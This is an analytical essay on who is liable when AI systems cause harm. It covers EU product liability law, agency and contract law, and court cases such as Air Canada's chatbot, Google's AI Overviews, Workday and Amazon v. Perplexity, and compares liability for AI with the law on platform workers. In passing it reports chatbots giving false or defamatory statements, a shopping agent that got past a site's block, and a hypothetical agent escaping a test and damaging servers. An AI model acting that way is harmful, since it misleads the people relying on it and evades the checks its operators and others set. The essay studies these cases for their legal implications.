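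The directive exempts free and open-source software only when it is supplied outside commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a volunteer's recall checker into its assistant and the checker fails, the company is liable, not the volunteer. A company therefore gains little by moving risky code to a non-profit organisation if it still sells the finished product. But a user who assembles an AI agent from free parts may have nobody to sue.

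The rule on add-ons creates a worse incentive. A provider is responsible for another company's add-on if it agrees to the connection or presents the add-on as part of its product. Making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands doesn't count as agreement. A provider could therefore reduce its liability by opening the assistant to every payment tool instead of vetting three and offering them as its own.

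A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it is also liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the modification didn't affect. The AI Act's rule of thumb for modified models is based on computation, whereas this test is based on purpose and risk. Deleting an approval step could therefore count as a substantial modification, even though it takes no computation. The modifier has a reason to keep its changes small or describe them as small, and the original provider has a reason to forbid changes in its terms so that no one can say it agreed to them.

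### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have given people suing for negligence under national law access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI system did. Which losses counted would have depended on national law, so the proposal could have helped some victims of discrimination.

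The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its work programme for that year, the Commission had given another reason, that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal.

The European Parliament debated the issue again on October 22, 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. Her comparison is a weak argument for a new law because the product liability rules already treat a faulty AI system much like a faulty charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.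 That reply is a better answer to calls for more safety requirements than to calls for compensation, which the AI Act doesn't provide.

Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development, where the new directive leaves a gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over harm before commercial release. Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive may well not cover an agent that escapes from a test, then, unless a court regards the test itself as commercial use. If the agent damages another company's servers, that company can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can.

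## Tool or legal agent: contracts, company statements and hiring software

Product liability law compensates people for injuries and property damage. Whether a user must pay for something an AI agent agreed to buy, or a company must honour what its chatbot told a customer, is mainly a matter for contract law and agency law. Both usually treat software as the tool of whoever uses it.

### Contracts that software makes

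The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American case law, holds that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent. Agency requires both sides to consent, which a program can't do.

Businesses were already making contracts by computer, and legislators needed a way to make them binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. According to UETA's official comments, it is a tool, and its user is generally responsible for the results.

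Treating software as its user's tool works well at low autonomy. If a woman sets up a script to reorder dishwasher tablets, she chooses the shop, product, quantity and trigger, so it is hardly a fiction that she made the contract herself. A purchasing assistant that can choose any shirt under $30 stretches the idea a little, but its user agreed to that range in advance.

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to buy one shirt, and it negotiates a price of $24 by accepting a monthly delivery plan with a cancellation fee. The user never considered a subscription, and no programmer wrote one into the software. The law can still treat the contract as hers, but only because she switched the assistant on. Agency law would give her better grounds for getting out of it, since a human assistant told to buy one shirt would normally have no authority to take out a subscription. The Uniform Electronic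 Transactions Act (UETA) lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's software, such as ordering 100 shirts instead of 10, but it is unclear whether that covers a mistake by the buyer's own AI agent.

UETA's drafters explained in their comments that they wrote the Act for programs that stay within preset limits. They added that courts may need to read "electronic agent" differently if programs learn to act autonomously and not just automatically.

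### Whose knowledge counts

Whether a contract is enforceable can also depend on what the parties knew. In many countries, a buyer who realises that the seller has made a serious mistake about the terms can't hold the seller to the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this rule to trades between programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of market prices. B2C2's program then sold about 309 Ether at roughly 10 Bitcoin each, around 250 times the market rate. The buyers were customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing automatically. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed 10 Bitcoin as a fallback price for when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a proper one. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

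Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 should not profit from it. Four of the five judges disagreed. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote it until the trades. He had not expected the fault or set the price to exploit a mistake. The majority also thought the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

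The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent whose developer sets no prices. Suppose a shop lists a $900 coat for $9 by mistake, and a purchasing assistant buys it while the user is asleep. Neither the developer nor the user knew about the mistake, so the shop might have to deliver. But the assistant's log may include a note that the price is probably an error. If a human agent had noticed this, the law would generally have treated the principal as knowing it too. The user could therefore be better off with software than with an equally observant human assistant. Mance's test avoids this result because it depends on how the price would look to a reasonable person, so a court doesn't have to decide whose knowledge counts.

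### Air Canada's chatbot and Google's summaries

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, though the airline had no such policy (PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026)). Air Canada refused to pay, so Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

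The case is famous for the argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words come from the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who was describing what Air Canada's position amounted to "in effect", but many people, including Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*, attribute them to the airline. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. That argument is strange even when applied to human staff, since companies are generally responsible for what their call-centre staff tell customers.

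Rivers called the suggestion "a remarkable submission" and in February 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. He didn't have to choose between tool and legal agent, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to disagree.

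Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, are a harder case because they draw on other people's websites. According to the trade site PPC Land, German law has protected Google from direct liability for ordinary search results since the early 2000s. In 2026 two publishers sued in Munich over false claims in the overviews. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) recounts that one overview described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under changing names.

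On May 28 the Munich court issued an interim injunction against Google, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The court treated its AI Overviews as Google's own statements because they use their own words, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them like search results would leave the victims of such claims with no legal remedy. Google had argued that users could check the results themselves, and it maintains that the overviews "reflect" information on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

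The second reason is the strongest, because Google can't plausibly pass responsibility to a website that never made the claim. But that reason wouldn't apply if an overview accurately summarised a newspaper's false story, and the victim could sue the newspaper. The overview would then differ from an ordinary search result only in its rewording. A statement is more clearly the company's own when its software has added more to the source.

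Security Management reported that the court also denied the overviews free-speech protection because an algorithm produced them. That reasoning fits poorly with the finding that the overviews are Google's own statements. The court would probably have reached the same result without it, because German law gives little protection to factual claims shown to be false.

Google announced that it would appeal. Schneier thinks the ruling could devastate AI Overviews if it stands, and estimates that they produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. His figure applies an error rate of about 10% to more than 5 trillion searches a year, as if every search produced a summary. The real number must be lower, but it is still far too high for anyone to check the summaries by hand.

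### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and got the rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the laws he relied on didn't cover it.

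Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. As Mobley described it, Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way."

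Lin contrasted this with simpler tools. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet doesn't help determine whom to hire. A company whose email program delivers the rejections isn't an agent either.

The alleged legal agent here is Workday, the company. Lin came close to calling the software itself an agent when she wrote that the statutes don't distinguish between delegating to "an automated agent versus a live human one". Her point was that the function matters, regardless of how the vendor performs it.

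She supported this with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who buy the tool don't know this, so they aren't liable for intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable. This is a good argument for covering vendors, and the law could already cover them through the word "agent", which Congress had included in it.

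The law firm Akin thinks the ruling relied heavily on how automated Workday's software was and how much authority it had to decide. But software can be highly automated and have little discretion. A hospital's software might reject every applicant without a nursing licence. It may run all night with no human involved, yet it only applies the hospital's own rule. A second program might rank licensed nurses by predicted performance and leave every rejection to a recruiter. The second program is less autonomous, but it has more influence over who gets the job, and its vendor looks more like an agent under Lin's reasoning. The rejection in the middle of the night is therefore weak evidence of discretion, because a licence check could have sent the same email. It was enough at a stage where the judge had to draw reasonable inferences in Mobley's favour.

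A vendor that wants to stay a toolmaker could have its customers set every criterion and weight. The software might then discriminate less or more, depending on what the customers choose, but the choice would at least be made by an employer that the law clearly covers.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 and let Mobley argue that the tools had a disproportionate effect on certain groups. In May 2025 she let him notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought the applicants could rely on common evidence even though employers gave Workday's recommendations different weight. In 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from this kind of discrimination, HR Dive reported.

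On June 22, 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Workday would be directly liable under that law for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers were also liable. The plaintiffs had not yet had to prove at trial that the tools discriminated.

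### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In 2025, the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an Assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI agents out. The dispute is about whether a user's permission is enough to let a shopping agent use a site that forbids it.

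In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing it of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's store. According to the letter, Amazon blocked Comet in August and Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself.

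Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Mondaq reports that she barred Perplexity's AI agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. In her view, the customers' permission was not enough. She relied on a 2016 case in which a company kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop.

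The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order and then overturned it on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Smith added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals.

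The court never decided whether a user's permission overrides a site's ban, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon at all. Smith stressed that the ruling created no new legal regime for AI agents and did not address Perplexity's liability in other contexts, such as claims for compensation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the original injunction "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the hacking law to AI agents. That seems harsh, since the judge herself had described the ruling as a close call.

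Much depended on where the software ran. If Perplexity had run the same Assistant through a browser in its own data centre, its servers would have contacted Amazon directly and Perplexity could well have lost, even though the Assistant would have been just as autonomous and bought the same things. Providers now have a reason to run shopping agents on the user's own computer, but this does little to address Amazon's complaints that the agents conceal their identity and put customers' data at risk.

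Smith's reasoning also fits best when the user has asked for the purchase. It would be much less convincing if an AI agent broke into a system no human had told it to enter.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In its August opinion, the court had noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, and Amazon turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter because the August ruling was limited to the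 evidence the court had at the time.

Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, that month. A popup told Muse users that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This follows naturally from the Ninth Circuit's view, because if the AI agent is the customer's tool, the customer has broken Amazon's rules. Perplexity's success in court could leave its users at greater risk, at least of losing their Amazon accounts.

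### How companies describe their software

In each of these disputes, the company described its software in a way that made somebody else responsible.

| Company | Its description in the dispute | Who would have been responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | In effect, a separate entity | The chatbot, so nobody |
| Google | A reflection of the web | Other websites, and readers who didn't check |
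| Workday | A tool that applies employers' criteria | The employers |
| Perplexity | "Mere computer software" | The user |

Perplexity wrote in a November 2025 blog post, quoted by TipRanks, that software used to be a tool "like a wrench" but is now "also becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent". It accused Amazon of denying people the "right to hire labor", according to SiliconANGLE. In court, however, it argued that its Assistant had no intent apart from what the user told it to do.

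These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a wrench and an employee can both serve the user. Taken literally, however, the blog post makes Perplexity look like a staffing agency that supplies workers and keeps directing them, and such an agency is responsible for more than a wrench maker is. Amazon similarly argued that Perplexity was responsible for the Assistant's autonomous actions because Perplexity's servers directed them, and it quoted Perplexity's statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper."

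Workday's marketing hurt its case more than Perplexity's did. In court, Workday said that it simply provided a tool, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Its website advertised that it could cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and Judge Lin cited this when she let the case proceed. An advertisement that explains what software does is reasonable evidence of how it works. Perplexity's talk of employees is closer to a metaphor, so a judge learns more from the screenshots and servers.

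### Whether agency law fits AI agents

Hardly anyone argues that today's software can be a legal agent, but scholars disagree about how much of agency law is still useful. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has urged society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that agency law provides a good list of things that can go wrong, but that software engineering often has better remedies.

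Desai and Riedl's main example is the API, a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. Suppose a shop's API lets an AI agent reserve goods but not pay for them. The AI agent can't overspend through that API, no matter how badly it misunderstands its instructions. A human agent who has the principal's credit card can ignore the same restriction, and the law can only punish him afterwards, which has no effect on software. They also rely on alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and on AI agents explaining their actions so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

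They accept that agency law is ahead of computer science in one respect, because it requires a legal agent to be loyal to the principal and avoid conflicts of interest. They found neither duty in computer science and want developers to include both in alignment training.

Comet is a difficult example for their argument about APIs because it doesn't need Amazon's permission to use one. It reads and clicks on the page as a shopper would, so Amazon's servers can reject its orders only if they can detect it. Technical safeguards also don't settle who pays when they fail. An API might have stopped the assistant from agreeing to the shirt subscription, but once it has agreed, the user and the seller need a rule about whether the contract binds her.

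*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference, is more sceptical about loyalty. An AI agent takes instructions from the company that trains its model, the company that hosts the model, the developer who builds a product on it and the user, and the developer's instructions usually override the user's for safety reasons. A legal agent is supposed to be loyal to one principal unless everyone consents. Software loyal only to its user might also help that user commit crimes. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the service, which would take full responsibility for what its AI agent does.

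Schneier puts the responsibility on whoever deploys the AI agent. That is easy to apply to Air Canada's chatbot, which the airline put on its own website, but harder to apply to a purchasing assistant, which the user switches on and the provider runs. If the user counts as the deployer, she pays for the unwanted subscription. If the provider is her legal agent, it may owe her compensation for exceeding its authority, and it would have to tell her about any commission it earns from the shop. Vicarious liability, modelled on employers' liability for their employees, is another way to hold the provider liable.

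The case for treating the provider as a legal agent is strongest when its software chooses the shop and negotiates the terms, as a human broker would. It is weak for the dishwasher script, whose owner made all those choices. Lin's distinction between applying someone's criteria by rote and taking part in the decision could separate these cases, though many assistants will fall between them. Providers would also try to avoid the role by contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that parties can change many of an agent's duties by agreement, and that providers already use their terms of service to cap liability and send disputes to arbitration. Unless there are some duties that users can't waive, a provider could be called a legal agent and still owe its users very little.

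## Employee or contractor: platform work and its use as a model for AI

Courts could hold a company liable for its AI agents as an employer is liable for its employees. They would then have to decide which agents resemble employees and which resemble contractors. Judges have long drawn this distinction for human workers, and since the early 2010s they have had to draw it for drivers and couriers who get work through an app.

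### The control test and the ABC test

Under the traditional American test, a worker is an employee if the firm has the right to control how they do the work, and not only the result. A homeowner tells a plumber which tap to mend but leaves the method to him, so he is a contractor. A supermarket tells a cashier when to arrive, what to wear and how to handle refunds, so she is an employee. Judges also consider who supplies the tools, how long the relationship lasts and whether the firm pays by the hour or by the job. Most of these factors are matters of degree, and judges have no fixed formula for combining them.

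California's Supreme Court adopted a stricter test for wage claims in 2018, and the legislature extended it in AB5, a law that took effect on January 1, 2020. Under this "ABC test", a worker is an employee unless the firm proves all three parts.

| Part | What the firm must prove | How it applies to a ride-hailing driver |
|---|---|---|
| A | The worker is free from its control, both in the contract and in practice | Disputed, because drivers choose their hours but the app manages the trips |
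| B | The work is outside the firm's usual business | Depends on whether the firm sells rides or only software |
| C | The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind | Hard to prove for someone who drives only through apps |

Only part A directly measures how independent the worker is. In one of the court's examples, a bakery that regularly hires cake decorators to work on its custom cakes fails part B. It would fail even if it let them decorate however they liked.

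The control test is hard to apply to platform workers because they have more freedom than most employees in some respects and less in others. A driver can log off for a month without asking anyone, or work for two competing apps on the same evening. But the company typically sets the fare, allocates the trips, collects ratings and can block the driver from the app. Nearly a third of platform workers in a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Drivers in other countries told the organisation that, although they were formally free to refuse rides, they accepted some they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

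### What Uber changed in California

Uber began loosening its control over California drivers just before AB5 took effect. From December 2019, drivers could see a trip's destination and their estimated earnings before accepting it, and could now decline trips without affecting their status in Uber's rewards programme. *Keeping you in the driver's seat*, published by Uber, attributes the changes to driver feedback and new state laws, and says they applied only in California.

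In January 2020, Uber also capped its fee at 25% of the fare on ordinary trips and began showing passengers an estimated price range instead of a fixed price. In a trial, drivers at three airports could set their own fares, as reported in Michigan Public's *Due To New California Law, Uber Allows Some Drivers To Set Their* (2020). Uber later offered this option more widely, and drivers could ask for up to five times the base fare. Axios' *Uber rolls out changes to California ride-hailing in wake of new law* (2020) described the company as giving drivers more autonomy "in practice and appearance".

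These features helped Uber with part A, and perhaps with part C, since someone who sets prices looks more like a business owner. They didn't help with part B, where Uber argued that its core business was technology, not transport. In August 2020 Judge Ethan Schulman, who now handles the coordinated ChatGPT cases, rejected that argument and ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as contractors. An appeals court upheld his order in October, but the order had not taken effect when Californians voted on the question in November.

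Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart drafted a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to exempt their drivers and couriers from the employment rules. Hiltzik (2021), in *Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers to win their support*, reports that the companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, a national record for a ballot measure, and won nearly 60% of the vote. Business Insider cites a 2019 estimate by Barclays analysts that the exemption could save Uber alone as much as $500 million a year. These companies had enough money to get the legal threshold moved, an option that firms in the numerical model don't have. California's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

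Proposition 22 also gave drivers some benefits of its own, including guaranteed earnings of 120% of the local minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile. The guarantee covers only "active time", from accepting a trip to completing it. Suppose a driver in 2021, when the state minimum wage was $14, was logged in for 40 hours, spent 25 of them on trips and drove 400 miles on those trips. The guarantee was:

1.2 × $14 × 25 + $0.30 × 400 = $540

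That comes to $13.50 for each hour logged in. At the time, the US tax authority put the cost of running a car at 56 cents a mile, which would leave this driver with $7.90 an hour. Many drivers earned more than the guaranteed minimum, but an employer would have had to pay at least $14 for every working hour and reimburse the driving costs. There would also have been a dispute over how much of the waiting counted as work.

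In April 2021, five months after the vote, Uber stopped letting drivers set their fares, went back to showing passengers a fixed price and dropped the 25% cap on its fee. In May it began giving advance trip information only to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) gives commercial reasons. When a driver asked for more than the base fare, 80% of passengers declined and did not request another ride. Passenger cancellations had risen 117% in a year, and pickup times had risen 56%. Uber also told the San Francisco Chronicle that a third of its California drivers were refusing more than 80% of requests, as reported in Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*.

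The figures on cancellations and pickup times are weak evidence about the features because the pandemic disrupted both driving and travel that year. The 80% figure is better evidence because it directly concerns the higher fares. Uber's explanation is probably true but incomplete. If the features were bad for business, the company had a strong reason to keep them only while it needed to persuade courts that drivers were independent. The features may also have been a campaign tactic to win drivers' support, as critics quoted by Hiltzik believe.

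It is less clear whether this was gaming. For about a year, drivers could turn down bad trips and ask for more money, which gave them some of the independence Uber claimed they had. Uber could grant and withdraw that independence through app updates.

### Middle categories in Italy, Spain and the UK

If platform workers fit neither category, legislators could add a third with some of the protections of employment. Several European countries did this before Uber existed or became widespread.

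Italian law recognised a middle category of contractors who work continuously for one client and coordinate with it. From 1996 clients owed pension contributions on these contractors' pay, starting at 10%, compared with about a third of pay for employees. In a 2017 law review article comparing middle categories, Miriam Cherry and Antonio Aloisi concluded that Italian businesses used this one as a cheaper substitute for employment. In 2006, for example, labour inspectors decided that more than 3,000 operators at the Atesia call centre in Rome were really employees. Legislators had tried to stop this in 2003 by requiring a specific project for each contract. In 2015 they dropped project contracts and extended employment protections to contractors whose work the client organises, a rule that Italy's highest court applied to food couriers in 2020.

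This history shows that some employers moved ordinary jobs into the cheaper category, but not how many. Some of the contractors might otherwise have been unemployed or worked off the books.

In Spain, by contrast, a 2007 law created a status that hardly anybody used, and there was little sign of employers moving their staff into it. The law gives self-employed people who earn at least 75% of their income from one client 18 working days of unpaid leave a year, and some compensation if the client ends the contract without good reason. A decade later, only about 10,000 of roughly three million self-employed people had registered. The worker has to get the client to acknowledge the dependence in a written contract, and a client who would rather avoid the obligations can hire somebody else. Cherry and Aloisi also blamed the burdensome requirements for the low take-up.

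The status also didn't settle whether platform workers were employees. A courier for the delivery app Glovo had signed such a contract, yet Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that he was an employee. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

In the UK, the middle category is called "worker". Workers get the minimum wage and paid holidays but no protection against unfair dismissal. The UK Supreme Court put Uber's drivers in this category in February 2021, partly because Uber set their fares. Two months later, Uber took fare-setting away from its drivers in California.

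The British "worker" category also has a lower boundary, and Deliveroo kept its couriers below it. In 2017, shortly before a hearing on whether the couriers could have a union recognised, the company gave them a new contract with a broad right to send a substitute. A worker has to do the work personally, so the right to substitute was enough to defeat the claim, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2023. Few couriers used substitutes, though the tribunal found that the right was genuine. It is hard to establish whether British employers also moved standard employees down into the worker category, because the official labour force survey distinguishes only employees from the self-employed.

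Cherry and Aloisi were more positive about Canada, where "dependent contractors" gained the right to bargain collectively as employees do. That category extended employees' rights to contractors without giving businesses a cheaper alternative to employment. In Italy, the main problem seems to have been that a firm could keep the same person in the same job for much less money.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

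The EU's Directive 2024/2831 instead keeps two categories but shifts the burden of proof. If facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* (2026) adds that public authorities can also trigger the presumption. This matters because a courier may not want to sue the company that provides all their income.

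The burden of proof matters in app work because the platform holds most of the records. It knows how its software allocates trips and what happens to people who decline them, while a courier sees only the offers on a phone. The EU's product liability directive uses presumptions for a similar reason.

In 2021, the European Commission proposed a bright-line rule under which any two of five signs of control would trigger the presumption of employment. Governments could not agree on it, and the final text leaves the meaning of control to national law, collective agreements and EU case law. Platforms therefore can't avoid the presumption by designing their apps to show only one of the five signs. But two couriers who use the same app can have different employment statuses in different countries.

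The directive also regulates the software platforms use, whatever a worker's employment status. Platforms have to tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts automated decisions of this kind. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

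Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, and that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistleblowers. According to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

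### The US federal rule

American federal law on minimum wages and overtime uses an "economic reality" test rather than an ABC test. The test is whether workers depend on the firm for work or are in business for themselves. The Labor Department keeps changing how it applies this test. In 2024 it replaced a 2021 rule (US Department of Labor (2024)). In May 2025 it stopped enforcing the 2024 rule and returned to guidance from 2008, as Mercer's *Employer resources on DOL's proposed independent contractor rule* (2026) explains. On November 19, 2026 it announced another rule, which takes effect on January 22, 2027.

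The new rule's two core factors are control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss through initiative or investment. Skill, the permanence of the relationship and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production can also count. The US Department of Labor (2026) advises that what the parties actually do matters more than what the contract allows. The rule doesn't override state law, so California's law is unaffected.

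This makes it harder for a firm to rely on freedoms that exist only in its terms of service, but it can also help firms. Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026) point out in *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App-Based Contractor Work* that powers a platform reserves but does not use may count for less. Under the traditional test, a right to control could count even if the firm never exercised it.

Lockridge (2026), in *New Independent Contractor Rule Gives Trucking More Clarity*, explains that requiring truck drivers to follow safety standards and take drug tests generally doesn't count as control. Without this exception, a haulage company might avoid checking its contractors' brakes for fear of being classed as their employer.

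### Treating AI like an employee

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) proposes applying employers' vicarious liability, known in the United States as respondeat superior, to AI. Employers bear this liability even if they were careful. An AI system can't pay compensation, so Lior compares it to a "judgment-proof" employee, one with too little money to be worth suing. The victim can recover only from the person or company behind the system, which is also best placed to take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. Lior uses the word "agent" but rejects the idea that AI should itself be liable.

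In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) would treat as employees only those algorithms over which a company "exercises substantial control" and from which it gets substantial benefits. He argues that corporate liability rules fit software badly because they date from a time when only humans could act for companies, and that some companies are already automating work to limit their liability. Under his proposal, a bank would be liable for a discriminatory lending algorithm as it would be for a discriminatory loan officer.

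Companies might gain most from automation where the law requires proof of intent. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that such laws could leave the use of AI agents immune from liability, since today's AI agents don't have intentions as humans do. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think existing doctrines can handle this problem. They argue that courts have never simply reported what was in somebody's mind when deciding intent, and that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it without making the system a legal person.

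### When less supervision means less liability

Lior would hold liable someone who controls the AI, and control is half of Diamantis's test, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions about doses. Without supervision, the agent's mistakes cause expected harm of 100. Having a pharmacist check the answers costs 20 and cuts the expected harm to 40. The table shows what the pharmacy's total costs would be.

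| Rule | With a pharmacist | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it supervises | 60 | 0 |
| Liable in either case | 60 | 100 |
| Liable only for negligence | 20 | 100 |

If liability follows supervision, the pharmacy saves 60 by dismissing the pharmacist, and its customers suffer more harm. The actual contractor rule is less extreme, since firms can be liable for choosing or instructing a contractor carelessly. But the example shows why the analogy with platform work can mislead. Uber's drivers lacked protections but gained some freedom in return when the company loosened its control, whereas nobody gains any worthwhile freedom when a pharmacy stops checking an AI agent's answers.

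One reply is to base liability on the power to control the AI, whether or not the company exercises that power. The pharmacy can still change the agent's instructions or switch it off, so dismissing the pharmacist wouldn't help it avoid liability. Diamantis seems to have something like this in mind in an earlier paper, where he would spare a company that is "not in sufficient control of the algorithm to fix it", since liability would achieve nothing (Diamantis (2020)). But his later phrase "exercises substantial control" leaves more room for a company to avoid liability by choosing not to look. Courts would make this easier if they borrowed the new federal rule's emphasis on actual practice. A company could also give up the power itself, for example by buying a system that only the supplier can alter. But it would still have chosen to use the system, and Lior's argument about how much AI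 a company uses would still apply.

Negligence law already discourages the pharmacy from dismissing its pharmacist. A careful pharmacy would spend 20 on a pharmacist to prevent 60 of harm, so a court should find the pharmacy careless if it doesn't. However, customers would have to prove what a pharmacist would have caught, and if the pharmacy was careful, they would bear the remaining 40 of harm.

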